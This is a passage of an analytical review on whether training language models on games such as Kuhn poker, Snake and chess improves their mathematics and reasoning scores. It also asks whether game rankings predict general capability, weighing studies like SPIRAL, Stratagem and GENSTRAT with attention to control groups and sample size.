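In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game. Kuhn poker uses only a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts in one chip, gets one card and may bet one more chip. In the negotiation game, two players trade goods such as wood and gold, which they value differently, and the player whose goods gain more value wins.

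The training repeats four steps:

1. The model plays both sides of a game. On each turn it reads a description of the position, writes out its reasoning and then gives a move.
2. When the game ends, the winning side scores 1 and the losing side −1, or both score 0 for a draw. Nobody grades the reasoning.
3. The program subtracts the average score so far for that game and that side.
4. If the result is positive, training makes everything the model wrote for that side more likely. If it is negative, training makes it less likely.

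The third step matters because the two sides don't have equal chances. Suppose the player who moves first at tic-tac-toe averages 0.4 and the other player averages −0.4. A draw then counts as −0.4 for the first player, who usually does better, and 0.4 for the second, who usually does worse. When Liu, Yu and colleagues left this step out, the model stopped writing out its reasoning, and its accuracy in mathematics fell from 35% to 12%.

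They measured the effect on eight benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Six cover mathematics, one covers graduate-level science, and one covers many academic subjects. For comparison, they trained copies of each model to imitate 25,000 games won by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Before training | After imitating games | After self-play | Gain from self-play |
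|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 | 10.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 | 10.1 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 | 1.4 |

A gain of ten percentage points from such simple games is surprising. Kuhn poker alone raised Qwen3-4B-Base to 43.4, nearly as high as all three games together did. For the two Qwen3 base models, imitation produced more than half of the gain, so a large part of it did not depend on self-play. But imitation isn't a neutral comparison, because the smaller model also picks up the larger model's way of reasoning.

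### What an untrained model gets wrong

The three models that gained most are all base models. Developers have trained a base model to continue text, but not yet to follow instructions. It may be able to produce the right answer, but not in a form that the test accepts.

A model can score much higher on a chess test just by reliably giving an answer, even if it is only guessing. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), models were asked which of two moves was better. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B was right 12.7% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing. The version trained to follow instructions reliably gave an answer and got 52.4%, but it was still only guessing.

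Researchers also get very different scores from the same untrained model. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, Liu, Yu and colleagues measured 73.4% for Qwen3-4B-Base before their reinforcement learning and 78.2% after it. The same model's score rose from 65.8% to 76.0% in Feng, Yin and colleagues' *STRATAGEM* (2026), and from 26.0% to 77.0% in Shi, Han and colleagues' *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026). The final scores were close, so the size of the gain depended mostly on how well each team had got the untrained model to answer.

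Training on games gives a model practice in answering in the form a test requires. In Feng and colleagues' experiment, the same sentence in the instructions for the games and the mathematics problems tells the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box. A model that learns to follow this instruction when playing tic-tac-toe will lose fewer marks in algebra.

Format can't fully explain the gains, because Qwen3-4B-Base also rose from 47.2% to 58.5% on MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects, even though the untrained model had seen a few worked examples first. Tic-tac-toe doesn't teach chemistry or law, so the model must have made better use of what it already knew, perhaps by reasoning more carefully before it answered. This improvement is useful, but it resembles that of a pupil who learns to read the question properly and show her working, which can raise her marks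 in every subject without making her cleverer.

The last two models in the table had already had this kind of training, and they gained only 2.0 and 1.4 points. Their results are a better guide to how game training would affect a finished product. All five models have about 8 billion parameters or fewer, so the experiment can't show whether much larger models would benefit.

### An active control group for a language model

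Children in a chess trial can try harder because an adult hopes they will do well, or improve just by taking the same test twice. Neither happens with a language model, but almost any further training can change how it sets out its answers. The equivalent of an active control group is therefore a second copy of the model that gets the same amount and kind of training, with the same answer format, but without whatever the game is supposed to teach.

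This comparison is especially important for Qwen models. Shao and colleagues found in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) that random or even wrong rewards can raise some Qwen models' scores in mathematics. A random reward contains no information about mathematics, so it may work by strengthening useful habits the model already had. So if a Qwen model does better at mathematics after playing poker, that alone doesn't show that it learned anything from poker.

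To try to rule out unreliable rewards as the cause of the improvement, Liu, Yu and colleagues trained a model against an opponent that moved at random. The model's performance collapsed, which they take as evidence that unreliable rewards were not enough. But a run that breaks down is a poor control, because it doesn't show what such rewards would do in a stable run.

Liu, Yu and colleagues also trained models against fixed opponents, including Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite. These models improved less than those trained by self-play, which suggests that the quality of the opposition matters. One model's win rate against Gemini rose from 0% to 62.5%, while the self-play model kept winning about half its games against a recent copy of itself. In their view, the first model was exploiting a fixed opponent's weaknesses, while the second kept facing a new challenge. The even score is weak evidence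 that the challenge kept growing, because a model that had stopped learning would also win about half its games against itself.

Octothinker, a model from the Llama family, provides some evidence that the effect isn't limited to Qwen. It gained 8.0 points from self-play but only 1.2 from imitation. However, its developers had designed its earlier training to make it respond well to reinforcement learning, so it may not be typical of Llama models.

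### Snake and a random-reward control

Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) provide the best control in *Play to Generalize*. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an instruction-following model that reads images and text, on positions from a version of *Snake* in which two snakes compete for apples on a 10-by-10 board. For each position, the model had to name the best next move, which brings its snake closer to an apple without killing the snake, and the worst, which loses the game. It earned 1 point for a correct answer and 0.1 for the right format.

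In the control condition, the model answered the same questions about the same kind of positions, but randomly chosen moves counted as correct. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three groups of tests that include pictures.

| Training | Mathematics | Arithmetic about scenes of 3D blocks | Geometry |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7 | 54.9 | 44.8 |
| *Snake* with random rewards | 47.5 | 55.4 | 47.5 |
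| Imitating correct *Snake* answers | 38.0 | 71.5 | 32.1 |
| *Snake* with correct rewards | 49.4 | 82.6 | 55.0 |

Random rewards made little difference outside geometry, and in geometry they produced only about a quarter of the gain. The rest must have come from learning which moves were right. This is good evidence that training on a game can cause gains on other tasks, and the comparison is cleaner than in most of the school trials. The earlier result with random rewards came from mathematics problems in text, which may be why it didn't recur here.

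The model improved by 27.7 points on the block scenes but only 1.7 in mathematics, the subject that Xie and colleagues emphasize. The large gain also isn't specific to training on games. They tested six models that other teams had trained from the same starting point on mathematics or other reasoning problems, and four of those scored between 76% and 83% on the block scenes. Some had been trained on similar questions, but reinforcement learning on several different subjects seems to improve this ability.

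The training also included some mathematics. The instructions for *Snake* included hints written by another language model, such as finding the nearest apple by counting steps along the grid. Without these hints, the average over the three groups was 59.5 instead of 62.3.

Xie and colleagues also trained the model on Rotation, a task in which it is given two pictures of an object and must determine whether the object has turned by 90 or 180 degrees. *Snake* helped more with coordinates and algebraic expressions, and Rotation helped more with angles and lengths. Each task helped most with the problems it resembles, as common-elements theory predicts.

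After training on both tasks, the model scored 50.6% in mathematics, slightly above the 50.1% of MM-Eureka, a model trained on mathematics itself. It led by 28.7 points in geometry, but entirely because of one of the two tests, on which MM-Eureka scored 3.8% and the untrained model 45.6%. A drop that large seems more likely to come from answers in the wrong form than from lost knowledge of geometry. On the other test, MM-Eureka led by 53.1% to 51.0%.

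### One game or several

Feng and colleagues repeated the self-play experiment on Qwen3-4B-Base with the published code for SPIRAL. The average over the same eight benchmarks rose from 33.1 to 37.5, a gain of 4.4 points compared with 10.5 in the original experiment. The size of the gain is therefore uncertain, but the smaller gain doesn't refute the original result, because they used less computing hardware and may have scored some tests differently.

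Their own method, Stratagem, uses the same three games but changes the reward. Feng and colleagues thought that a model rewarded only for winning might learn rules that are useless elsewhere, such as "a king beats a queen". So they had GPT-4 read a sample of the games and grade the reasoning in two ways. One grade, from 0 to 1, measures how well the reasoning would apply outside the game. The other, from −1 to 1, measures whether it develops from turn to turn. The training signal becomes:

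signal = game result relative to average × generality grade + 0.2 × development grade

Suppose a win is worth 1. If the model won by comparing expected payoffs and its reasoning deepened during the game, the signal is 1 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.2. If it relied only on facts about the cards and its reasoning stayed the same, the signal is 0 and the model learns nothing from winning.

Stratagem raised the average to 43.3, well above the repeated SPIRAL run. Some of that improvement may have little to do with games, because GPT-4's grades directly reward the kind of reasoning that mathematics requires. A control group could test this if GPT-4 graded its reasoning in the same way, but about something other than games.

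Training on one game worked almost as well as training on all three:

| Training with Stratagem | Average over eight benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 33.1 |
| Simple negotiation only | 40.4 |
| Tic-tac-toe only | 40.7 |
| Kuhn poker only | 42.0 |
| All three games | 43.3 |

Feng and colleagues stress that training on several games helped most with competition mathematics. On one test, the model scored 20.0% after training on all three games and 13.3% after training on tic-tac-toe or poker alone, but the test has only 30 questions, so the difference is six correct answers against four. The similar results for three very different games are more informative. If each game taught its own kind of thinking, tic-tac-toe and poker should have helped with different problems. Most of the benefit more likely came from something the three kinds of training had in common, such as practice at reasoning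 before giving an answer.

Stratagem also beat SPIRAL on all five reported tests when used on a version of the model that already follows instructions. The comparison did not include the same model without game training, so it doesn't show how much that training helped.

### Training on chess

Chess is much harder than tic-tac-toe and allows a closer comparison with the school trials. *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform where language models play chess against each other. The researchers trained one model, Qwen3-8B, in two stages. It first imitated conversations about chess, along with moves and reasoning selected from games on the platform. Then it practised choosing moves, with rewards from the chess engine Stockfish. Its rating on the platform rose from 1,335 to 1,776.

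They then tested the model on logic, mathematics, programming and reading, and also tried reinforcement learning on mathematics instead of chess.

| Training | Logic puzzles | Competition mathematics | Programming (LiveCodeBench) | Programming (BigCodeBench) | Predicting what code does | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.9 | 18.6 | 25.2 | 41.3 | 73.3 | 85.2 |
| Chess imitation | 30.4 | 15.4 | 27.5 | 41.4 | 68.0 | 82.8 |
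| Chess imitation, then chess rewards | 48.0 | 19.3 | 25.2 | 39.8 | 72.3 | 83.6 |
| Chess imitation, then mathematics rewards | 42.4 | 19.7 | 25.2 | 39.4 | 73.3 | 84.1 |
| Mathematics rewards only | 28.0 | 21.3 | 25.2 | 42.4 | 77.5 | 85.5 |

Chess training produced one large gain, on the logic puzzles, in which the solver works out who lives in which house from clues such as "Eric is the teacher" and "the teacher uses an iPhone". The fully trained model's average across the other five tests fell by 0.7 points. Training on mathematics alone did at least as well as full chess training on each of those five.

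The chess imitation stage prepared the model for later gains in logic, and it mattered more than the subject of the later practice. After that stage, mathematics rewards raised the logic score to 42.4%, compared with 48.0% for chess rewards. Without it, mathematics rewards raised the score only to 28.0%.

Through imitation, the model may have learned a habit of writing longer and more careful reasoning. Liu, He and colleagues compared its answers before and after training and found that the chess-trained model worked through the clues in more steps and often checked its solution at the end. On two of the hardest examples, it wrote so much that it ran out of space before answering. They had tested all versions with Qwen3-8B's built-in mode for long reasoning switched off, so the chess training may have partly replaced something the model could already do with that mode on.

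Hwang and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning can teach language models chess in the first place. They trained two Qwen2.5 models and Llama-3.1-8B on 19,200 positions from chess puzzles. A separate chess network scored each move by the chance of winning after it, so the models got credit for moves that were good but not the best. All the models levelled off at solving 25 to 30% of puzzles, while players rated 1,800 solve about two thirds. Training the models to imitate 1,000 examples of reasoning by a stronger model, OpenAI's o3, did not raise this limit.

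The models seem to have lacked basic knowledge of chess. Before training, none of them got a single test case right when asked to work out the position after one to five moves. Hwang and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning mainly strengthens abilities a model already has, and that it works so well for mathematics because the models' original training included a great deal of it.

A later experiment supports this. In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a large amount of chess data, including strong moves and sequences of best play. After reinforcement learning, it beat gpt-oss-120b, a much larger general model, on several chess tests. The ceiling Hwang and colleagues found was therefore not a fixed limit for models of this size. Both teams focused on chess, so their results provide little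 evidence about transfer to other tasks.

### How could a game improve mathematics?

Liu, Yu and colleagues argue that the games teach three reasoning habits that also help in mathematics. The first is case analysis, in which the model lists the possibilities and works through each one. The second is calculating expected value, which means weighing each outcome by its probability. For example, a player who holds the jack in Kuhn poker and faces a bet loses one chip by folding and two by calling, because the jack can't win. The third is pattern recognition, which includes noticing how an opponent has played in earlier rounds.

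To look for these habits, they had GPT-4.1 classify the reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 answers to mathematics problems. Late in training, the results were:

| Habit | Share of games | Share of mathematics answers |
|---|---|---|
| Case analysis | 72% | 71% |
| Expected value | 78% | 28% |
| Pattern recognition | 35% | 45% |

The explanation is plausible and fits common-elements theory, since poker and mathematics can share these procedures. But a model can show the same habit in both without having transferred it from one to the other. Case analysis is common in written mathematics, so the model had probably encountered it long before it was trained on poker. The 28% figure for expected value also seems high for ordinary mathematics problems, so GPT-4.1 may have applied the label loosely. It would help to know how often the habits appear after the same amount of training on something other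 than games.

A model's written reasoning also does not always show how it reached its answer. Dionisopoulos and colleagues found that a model first trained to name the single best move got better at chess through reinforcement learning, but its reasoning often stopped matching the move it chose. A model trained on sequences of several moves performed about as well, and its reasoning mostly stayed consistent with its choices. So a habit that appears more often in the written reasoning as scores rise may not have caused the improvement.

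Shi and colleagues avoided this problem by looking inside the network. They trained copies of the same models on identical data, some by reinforcement learning and others by imitation. They then chose questions that the reinforcement-learning copy answered correctly and the untrained model did not, and looked for features (patterns of activity in the network) that were more active in the reinforcement-learning copy on every kind of task. Switching these features off made that copy worse at a range of tasks. Strengthening them in the untrained model improved its performance without further training.

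Those experiments didn't involve games, but if game training works the same way, it improves mathematics mainly by strengthening general features the model already has. That would explain why three different games had similar effects, and why models that had already been through such training gained little. Shi and colleagues also found that imitation added many specialized features, and the copies they trained by imitation got worse at some general tests. This may be why imitating correct *Snake* answers lowered the mathematics score while practising with rewards raised it, but it doesn't explain why imitation helped most of the models that learned tic-tac-toe and poker.

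### Unfamiliar games and negotiation

The benchmarks in these studies are mostly mathematics, science, logic and programming questions. Like the tests in most of the human training studies, they don't involve an opponent. A few results from games are more relevant to strategic ability.

Liu, Yu and colleagues had their models play against Gemini-2.0-Flash at games the models had trained on and at three they had not. In Snake, the players compete on a board. In Pig Dice, they decide when to stop rolling, and in Truth and Deception, one player tries to mislead the other in conversation. The table gives win rates, including those of an instruction-following model not trained on these games.

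| Model | Negotiation (trained) | *Snake* (new) | Pig Dice (new) | Truth and Deception (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 15.6% | 7.8% | 0.2% | 49.6% |
| Instruction-following model | 46.2% | 25.2% | 97.6% | 75.5% |
| Trained on tic-tac-toe only | 30.5% | 28.1% | 97.6% | 79.9% |
| Trained on negotiation only | 39.1% | 26.4% | 98.6% | 82.8% |
| Trained on all three games | 33.2% | 31.6% | 99.8% | 84.0% |

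Training on tic-tac-toe raised the win rate at Pig Dice from 0.2% for the base model to 97.6%. The base model probably lost nearly every game because it didn't give valid moves, and the training fixed that. Tic-tac-toe has no element of chance, so the model can't have learned from it when to stop rolling.

The instruction-following model is a better comparison, though its developers had trained it on many other things. The model trained on all three games beat it by 6.4 points at *Snake*, 2.2 at Pig Dice and 8.5 at Truth and Deception. The Truth and Deception result is the most encouraging for strategic ability, because that game depends on what the other player believes.

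Xie and colleagues tested their model on seven Atari video games after training it on *Snake* and Rotation. Its total score was 2,251, against 1,253 for the model without that training. The total is misleading because the games use different scales, and *Ms. Pac-Man* alone accounts for 700 of the 998 extra points. The trained model scored higher in five games, the same in *Pong* and lower in *Breakout*.

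Stratagem also had higher win rates than SPIRAL at three unfamiliar games: 35% against 15% at Snake, 96% against 76% at Pig Dice, and 80% against 72% at Truth and Deception. Feng and colleagues say they played ten matches of each game, but ten matches can't produce a win rate of 76%, even if a draw counts as half a win. The actual number of matches is therefore unclear. If it was only about ten, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

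The results for negotiation are the least encouraging. The model trained only on negotiation won 39.1% of its negotiation games and the one trained on all three games won 33.2%, while the instruction-following model won 46.2% without any such practice. Unlike in most real bargaining, one player's gain in score in the training game is always the other's loss, so the model gets no reward for a deal that leaves both sides better off, as a salary agreement can.

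## Do language models that win at games also do well at other tasks?

Someone choosing a language model for a job may only want to know whether the model that wins at chess or poker is likely to be better at her task too, not whether training on games would improve it. Researchers study this question of predictive value much as they do with chess players, but with models in place of people.

### Comparing two rankings

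*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes tournaments in chess, two-player poker and Werewolf on Google's platform for games between language models. In Werewolf, two of the eight players are secretly werewolves, and the others try to identify them by talking and voting. The models came from five companies, and nobody had trained them specially for the tournaments. The table ranks nine of them at chess and poker.

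| Model | Chess rank | Poker rank | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 7 | 36 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2 | 6 | 16 |
| o3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| Grok 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 7 | 9 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 4 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 | 5 | 16 |

The rank correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For *n* models without ties:

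rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) ÷ (*n*(*n*² − 1))

The squared differences in rank add up to 106, so the correlation is 1 − (6 × 106) ÷ 720, or 0.12. Among these models, chess rank barely predicts poker rank.

Luck explains little of this, because each pair of models played 20,000 hands and played every deal twice with the cards swapped. Gemini 3 Pro may have lost because it was too cautious. It chose to put money into the pot in 55% of hands, compared with 96% for GPT-5.2, and folding that often against a single opponent loses money. But playing many hands isn't enough to win, since GPT-5 mini played 90% of them and lost the most. GPT-5 mini still won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro, so even a ranking in one game depends partly on who else is playing.

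Model rankings in chess and Werewolf were more alike, with Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash leading both. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues conclude that models are not consistently strong across games.

### A general factor in AI benchmarks

Models' scores on other tests correlate much more strongly with each other. *Benchmark correlations*, by the research group Epoch AI, compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. Even benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, had a median correlation of 0.68.

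When scores on many tests all correlate, researchers can ask how much of the variation is explained by a general factor, a single underlying number for each model. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports an analysis of 156 models on ten benchmarks in which one factor explained 75% of the variation. A typical benchmark therefore correlates at about √0.75 = 0.87 with the factor, and two typical benchmarks correlate at about 0.87 × 0.87 = 0.75 with each other. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor explained almost 70%, with signs of two smaller factors.

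The number and size of the factors depend on which models and tests researchers include. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a 2023 study of 29 models in which the average correlation between tests was only 0.56. That study found three factors while another found one, according to the *ADELE technical blog*. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found a single factor in 19 models, but scores on a coding test and a test of difficult academic knowledge were almost uncorrelated (0.04).

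Epoch AI uses the same idea in its Capabilities Index. As Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* explains, the index gives each model one capability number and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, which describes how sharply scores rise with capability. The index now covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, including chess puzzles and BALROG, a collection of games that test planning. Scores on these games will correlate with the index partly because they are used to calculate it, so the index isn't an independent check on them.

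Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that the main component explained about half the variation in models' benchmark scores. The games benchmark BALROG had a weight of 0.27 on that component, close to the 0.30 for a test of graduate-level science. Models that score well on science questions therefore tend to do well at these games too.

A general factor could be what Epoch AI calls "deep", meaning that models have one underlying ability that helps with everything, or "contingent", meaning that they have many separate abilities that improve together because developers work on all of them at once. If it is deep, scores on a game that no developer has prepared for should follow the general factor. If it is contingent, they might not. Epoch AI sees weak evidence for the contingent explanation in a smaller component on which several Claude models score highly.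 These models are good at operating computers but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics, which fits Anthropic's focus on coding.

### Which games follow general capability?

Model performance on some sets of games closely tracks general capability. *AI GameStore* (2026) tested models on games made for people, and the overall ranking had a correlation of 0.94 with an index of general capability from the testing company Artificial Analysis. This comparison included only seven models, and the paper calls the result preliminary.

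Individual games vary more in how closely their results match those of other tests. *lmgame-Bench* (2025) tested 13 models on six video games and compared eight of them on 20 other benchmarks. Scores on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, correlated with scores in mathematics and coding, while scores on the courtroom game *Ace Attorney* correlated with language scores. The researchers then used scores in five areas, such as coding and physics, to predict how the models would rank on each game. The predictions correlated with the actual rankings at 0.93 for Sokoban but only 0.25 for the number puzzle *2048* and 0.30 for *Super Mario Bros*.

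The high correlations are weak evidence, because freely fitting five weights to eight models gives a correlation of around 0.85 on average, even with random numbers. lmgame-Bench seems not to have allowed negative weights, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

The low correlations for *2048* and *Super Mario Bros* may be due to scores that were too similar or too noisy, and needn't mean that the games require unusual abilities. With the best setup, all the models scored between 105 and 129 at *2048*, where random play scored 100, so there was little difference between models to predict. In *Super Mario Bros*, GPT-4.1 averaged 2,126 points over three runs with a standard deviation of 1,778, and scores that vary this much between runs are unlikely to correlate strongly with scores on other tasks.

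*A Fast and Loose Clustering of LLM Benchmarks* grouped 27 benchmarks by how similarly models performed on them. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025), a benchmark of 100 newly generated positions that each have a single best move, fell into a group with tests of software engineering and other paid work, perhaps because all of these require several steps of reasoning. The grouping is rough, since many pairs of benchmarks had only a few models in common.

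How well game results match other measures also depends on the measure. In *clembench-2024* (2024), models' ranking in dialogue games agreed more closely with people's votes on which of two answers was better (0.65, with 30 models) than with a collection of standard tests (0.39, with 18 models).

### Games that no model has seen

In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) tried to keep models from relying on familiar games by generating new ones. Their program combined decks, betting rounds, auctions and chances to peek at the opponent's cards into 50 two-player games. Twelve models read the rules and played more than 40,000 matches.

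They then had ten of the models play six new games: three card games, a board game, a market and a contract negotiation. A model's rank in the original 50 games predicted its average result in the new ones almost perfectly.

| Rankings compared | Models | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 50 card games and six new games together | 10 | 0.95 |
| 50 card games and each new game separately | 10 | 0.66 to 0.88 |
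| LMArena and six new games together | 10 | 0.72 |
| LMArena and 50 card games | 11 | 0.75 |

LMArena, a leaderboard based on people's votes for the better of two answers, predicted performance on the new games less well than the card games did. With LMArena rank held constant, the correlation between performance on the card games and the new games was still 0.90 (95% confidence interval 0.34 to 1.00). This is the best evidence in these studies that models have something like a strategic ability beyond what a general leaderboard captures.

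The games all involved strategy, but they also ran on the same software, so part of the link could come from skill at following its rulebooks. LMArena is only one measure of general capability, and a test of difficult reasoning might have predicted the new games better.

In the negotiation, models that ranked higher in the card games claimed more for themselves (0.82), but rank was less closely linked to how much value the two sides created together (0.54). With one exception, only the five weaker models accepted deals that left them worse off than no deal.

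Even so, the tournament provides little evidence about skill at reading an opponent. Models played single deals and didn't remember earlier ones, so they had little chance to learn an opponent's habits. The strongest models had their largest lead in games where the best move depended on how the rest of the deal would unfold, and a smaller lead where it depended more on who the opponent was. Reasoning about the opponent was not associated with better results.

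GENSTRAT's results are compatible with the low correlation between chess and poker, because a model's peculiarities in any one game partly cancel out over 50 games. The higher correlation for the six new games together also suggests this. Models have also been trained on different amounts of text about chess and poker, whereas nobody had written about the generated games.

GPT-6 Astra, the current leader in GENSTRAT, also does well on very different tests. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, it scores 98% on the hardest tier of a research mathematics benchmark and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. But it ranked only fifth on LMArena among the eleven models compared.

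### Prompts and tools

A model's rank at a game can change when only the software around it changes. In lmgame-Bench, models first played from screenshots, then with added software that described the board in text and kept notes on earlier moves. Among the ten models that played *Candy Crush* both ways, the added software reversed the order of the top four.

| Model | Score from screenshots | Score with added software |
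|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 177 | 416 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 126 | 484 |
| o4-mini | 111 | 487 |
| o3 | 106 | 647 |

Random play scored 117, so anyone using the screenshot version would have concluded that o3 couldn't play at all. Most of these scores average three runs, but o3's come from one, so some of the reversal may be chance. *General Modular Harness for LLM Agents in Multi-Turn Gaming Environments* (2025) found that the wording of the instructions could also change a model's score by more than one standard deviation, even among carefully written prompts.

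Chess results also depend on the setup. On the ChessArena platform, the small model that Liu and colleagues had trained on chess ranked fifth when it received a list of legal moves and 28th when it didn't. An evaluator therefore has to decide which setup resembles the intended use. If a company will give the model good descriptions and a memory, the results with added software are a better guide.

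### The older model that was better at chess

GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, played chess far better than more capable models that came after it. According to Liu and colleagues, Carlini discovered in 2023 that it could play when given the game in PGN, the notation used for published game records, and deeper analysis found that it relied on memorized patterns. Someone who ranked OpenAI's models by chess skill would have badly overestimated this one's general ability.

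The way the question is asked may explain part of the anomaly. A model trained to continue text can read a list of moves as an unfinished game record and add the next one. A model trained for conversation usually gets a request for a move in ordinary language, which looks much less like the records it learned from. The later models may also have seen fewer chess games, or lost some of the skill when OpenAI trained them for other purposes. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving both kinds of model the same game record with no other text. If a newer model then played well, that would show it already had the skill.

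Game Arena, which gave every model the full game record as well as the current position, provides a milder example. OpenAI's o3 had a higher chess rating than its successor GPT-5.2 (1,009 against 933), but GPT-5.2 was clearly better at poker.

Training on a particular game weakens the correlation between a model's score on that game and its general capability, because the training raises that score and little else. Suppose a model's score is the sum of its general capability and the benefit of its training on that game, and the two are unrelated. If both vary equally across models, the score correlates with general capability at 1 ÷ √2, or 0.71. If the training benefit has twice the standard deviation of general capability, the correlation falls to 1 ÷ √5, or 0.45. The puzzle-solving model KinGPT is the extreme case because it had no general capability.

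A model can be trained on material from a game without its developers intending it. Fans have published transcripts of *Ace Attorney* online, and lmgame-Bench found that models whose answers resembled those transcripts did better at the game. This link disappeared after the researchers disguised the names, reworded the text and required the models to reason.

### How much specific data does a model need?

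A model that does badly at a game may lack general ability or may not have had the right examples. Marosi and Antal studied how these two causes interact in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026). They trained models to predict the next move in millions of chess positions but withheld training on one skill, responding to check. The models saw replies to check in the games they read but were never rewarded for predicting them.

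These models learned much of the skill anyway. When the player to move was in check, one of them gave about half of its probability to moves that ignored the check, compared with 2% for a normally trained model. But when there were at least two legal replies, its top-rated legal reply was the move actually played 64% of the time, compared with 68% for the normal model and 30% by chance. Models trained only on games without checks ranked the legal replies almost as well.

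Marosi and Antal then restored the missing training. Late in training, the chess models needed less than 1% of the data that a new model would need to reach the same level, or 3% to 7.5% counting the steps that restarted training. To test whether the models had become faster at learning any rule, the researchers taught them an equally difficult rule with the moves scrambled. The scrambled rule took 2.4 to 16 times as much data as the real one. The models learned the real rule quickly because they had already learned much of what it required.

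Models that missed the training fell further behind normal models as both improved at everything else, though they also needed less data to catch up. Over the range that Marosi and Antal measured, the odds that an untrained model would escape check correctly fell by a further factor of four relative to a normal model's. Two models with equal general ability can therefore differ greatly at one skill, and a small amount of training may close the gap.

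A low score may also be a poor predictor of how quickly a model could learn. Marosi and Antal compared pairs of models that scored near the bottom on a withheld skill. The higher-scoring model needed less data only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. A measure based on the models' general progress correctly predicted which one would need less data 85% of the time.

This substitution has limits. For the chess models, "general progress" meant progress at the rest of chess, so the experiment doesn't show that reading ordinary text can replace chess games. One model practised replying to knight checks, which a player can never block. It became much better at those replies, but slightly worse in positions where blocking was the only legal reply. However, Marosi and Antal found similar savings in a seven-billion-parameter language model that had seen little of the programming language Rust.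 It made up half of its deficit with 2.1% of the data a new model would have needed.

### Few models and different generations

Most studies that compare games with other tests include about ten models. With nine models, a correlation of 0.12 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.6 to 0.7. The chess and poker results do differ for those nine models, but another set of models might show a strong link. For AI GameStore's seven models, the correlation of 0.94 has an interval of about 0.6 to 0.99.

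These intervals assume that the models are independent, but several often come from the same company and may share training data and methods. With 12 independent models, a correlation of 0.75 has an interval of about 0.3 to 0.9. If models from the same company are so alike that the 12 provide only as much information as four independent ones, the interval widens to −0.8 to 0.99. In GENSTRAT, models from the same company chose the same move no more often than similarly strong models from different companies did, so the problem may be smaller than this for games.

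The range of generations in a study can matter even more. Newer models are better at almost everything, so scores on any two tests will tend to correlate if the models span several years. Epoch AI gives the example of a benchmark that covers models from 2019 to 2025. To use invented numbers, suppose three generations average 0, 2 and 4 points on each of two tests. Within each generation, scores on each test have a standard deviation of 1, and scores on the two tests are unrelated. The correlation across all the models is still 0.73, because differences between generations account for 73% of the total variance (2.67 of 3.67). The median correlation in Epoch AI's comparison is also 0.73, although the real benchmarks may well be related within generations too.

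The link can disappear among the strongest models, as expected from range restriction. In GENSTRAT, LMArena scores and card-game scores correlated at 0.75 across all eleven models, but at −0.37 among the top six. The negative figure doesn't show that better general models are worse at cards, because it comes from only six models with similar card-game scores. But buyers usually choose among the latest models, where 0.75 greatly overstates the link.

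The card games may still help with that choice. Among the five top models that played the six new games, rank in the card games correlated at 0.7 with the results. Five models are too few to establish this, but researchers could easily repeat the comparison with more models from a single generation.

### Strategic performance in real use

None of these studies compared a model's rank in games with how well it negotiated, set prices or made investments for real users. GENSTRAT comes closest, with a market and a contract negotiation, but both are simulations with fixed rules and scores. Work benchmarks, such as those that grouped with chess puzzles, are more realistic, but most have no opponent.

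A company that already uses models to negotiate with suppliers could provide better evidence by randomly assigning similar contracts to a dozen recent models from different developers and recording the terms each one obtained. It would also need each model's results on unfamiliar games and on a general index. If the game results predicted the terms better than the index alone did, the company would have a reason to use games when choosing its next model.

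## How far does the human evidence apply to AI systems?

Someone who hears that a language model has won a chess tournament may remember that chess lessons don't make children better at mathematics, and decide that the win says nothing about how the model would negotiate. This is an argument from analogy:

1. Training at a game does not broaden people's abilities.
2. AI systems acquire skill at games in a relevantly similar way.
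3. Therefore an AI system's skill at a game is no sign of broad strategic ability.

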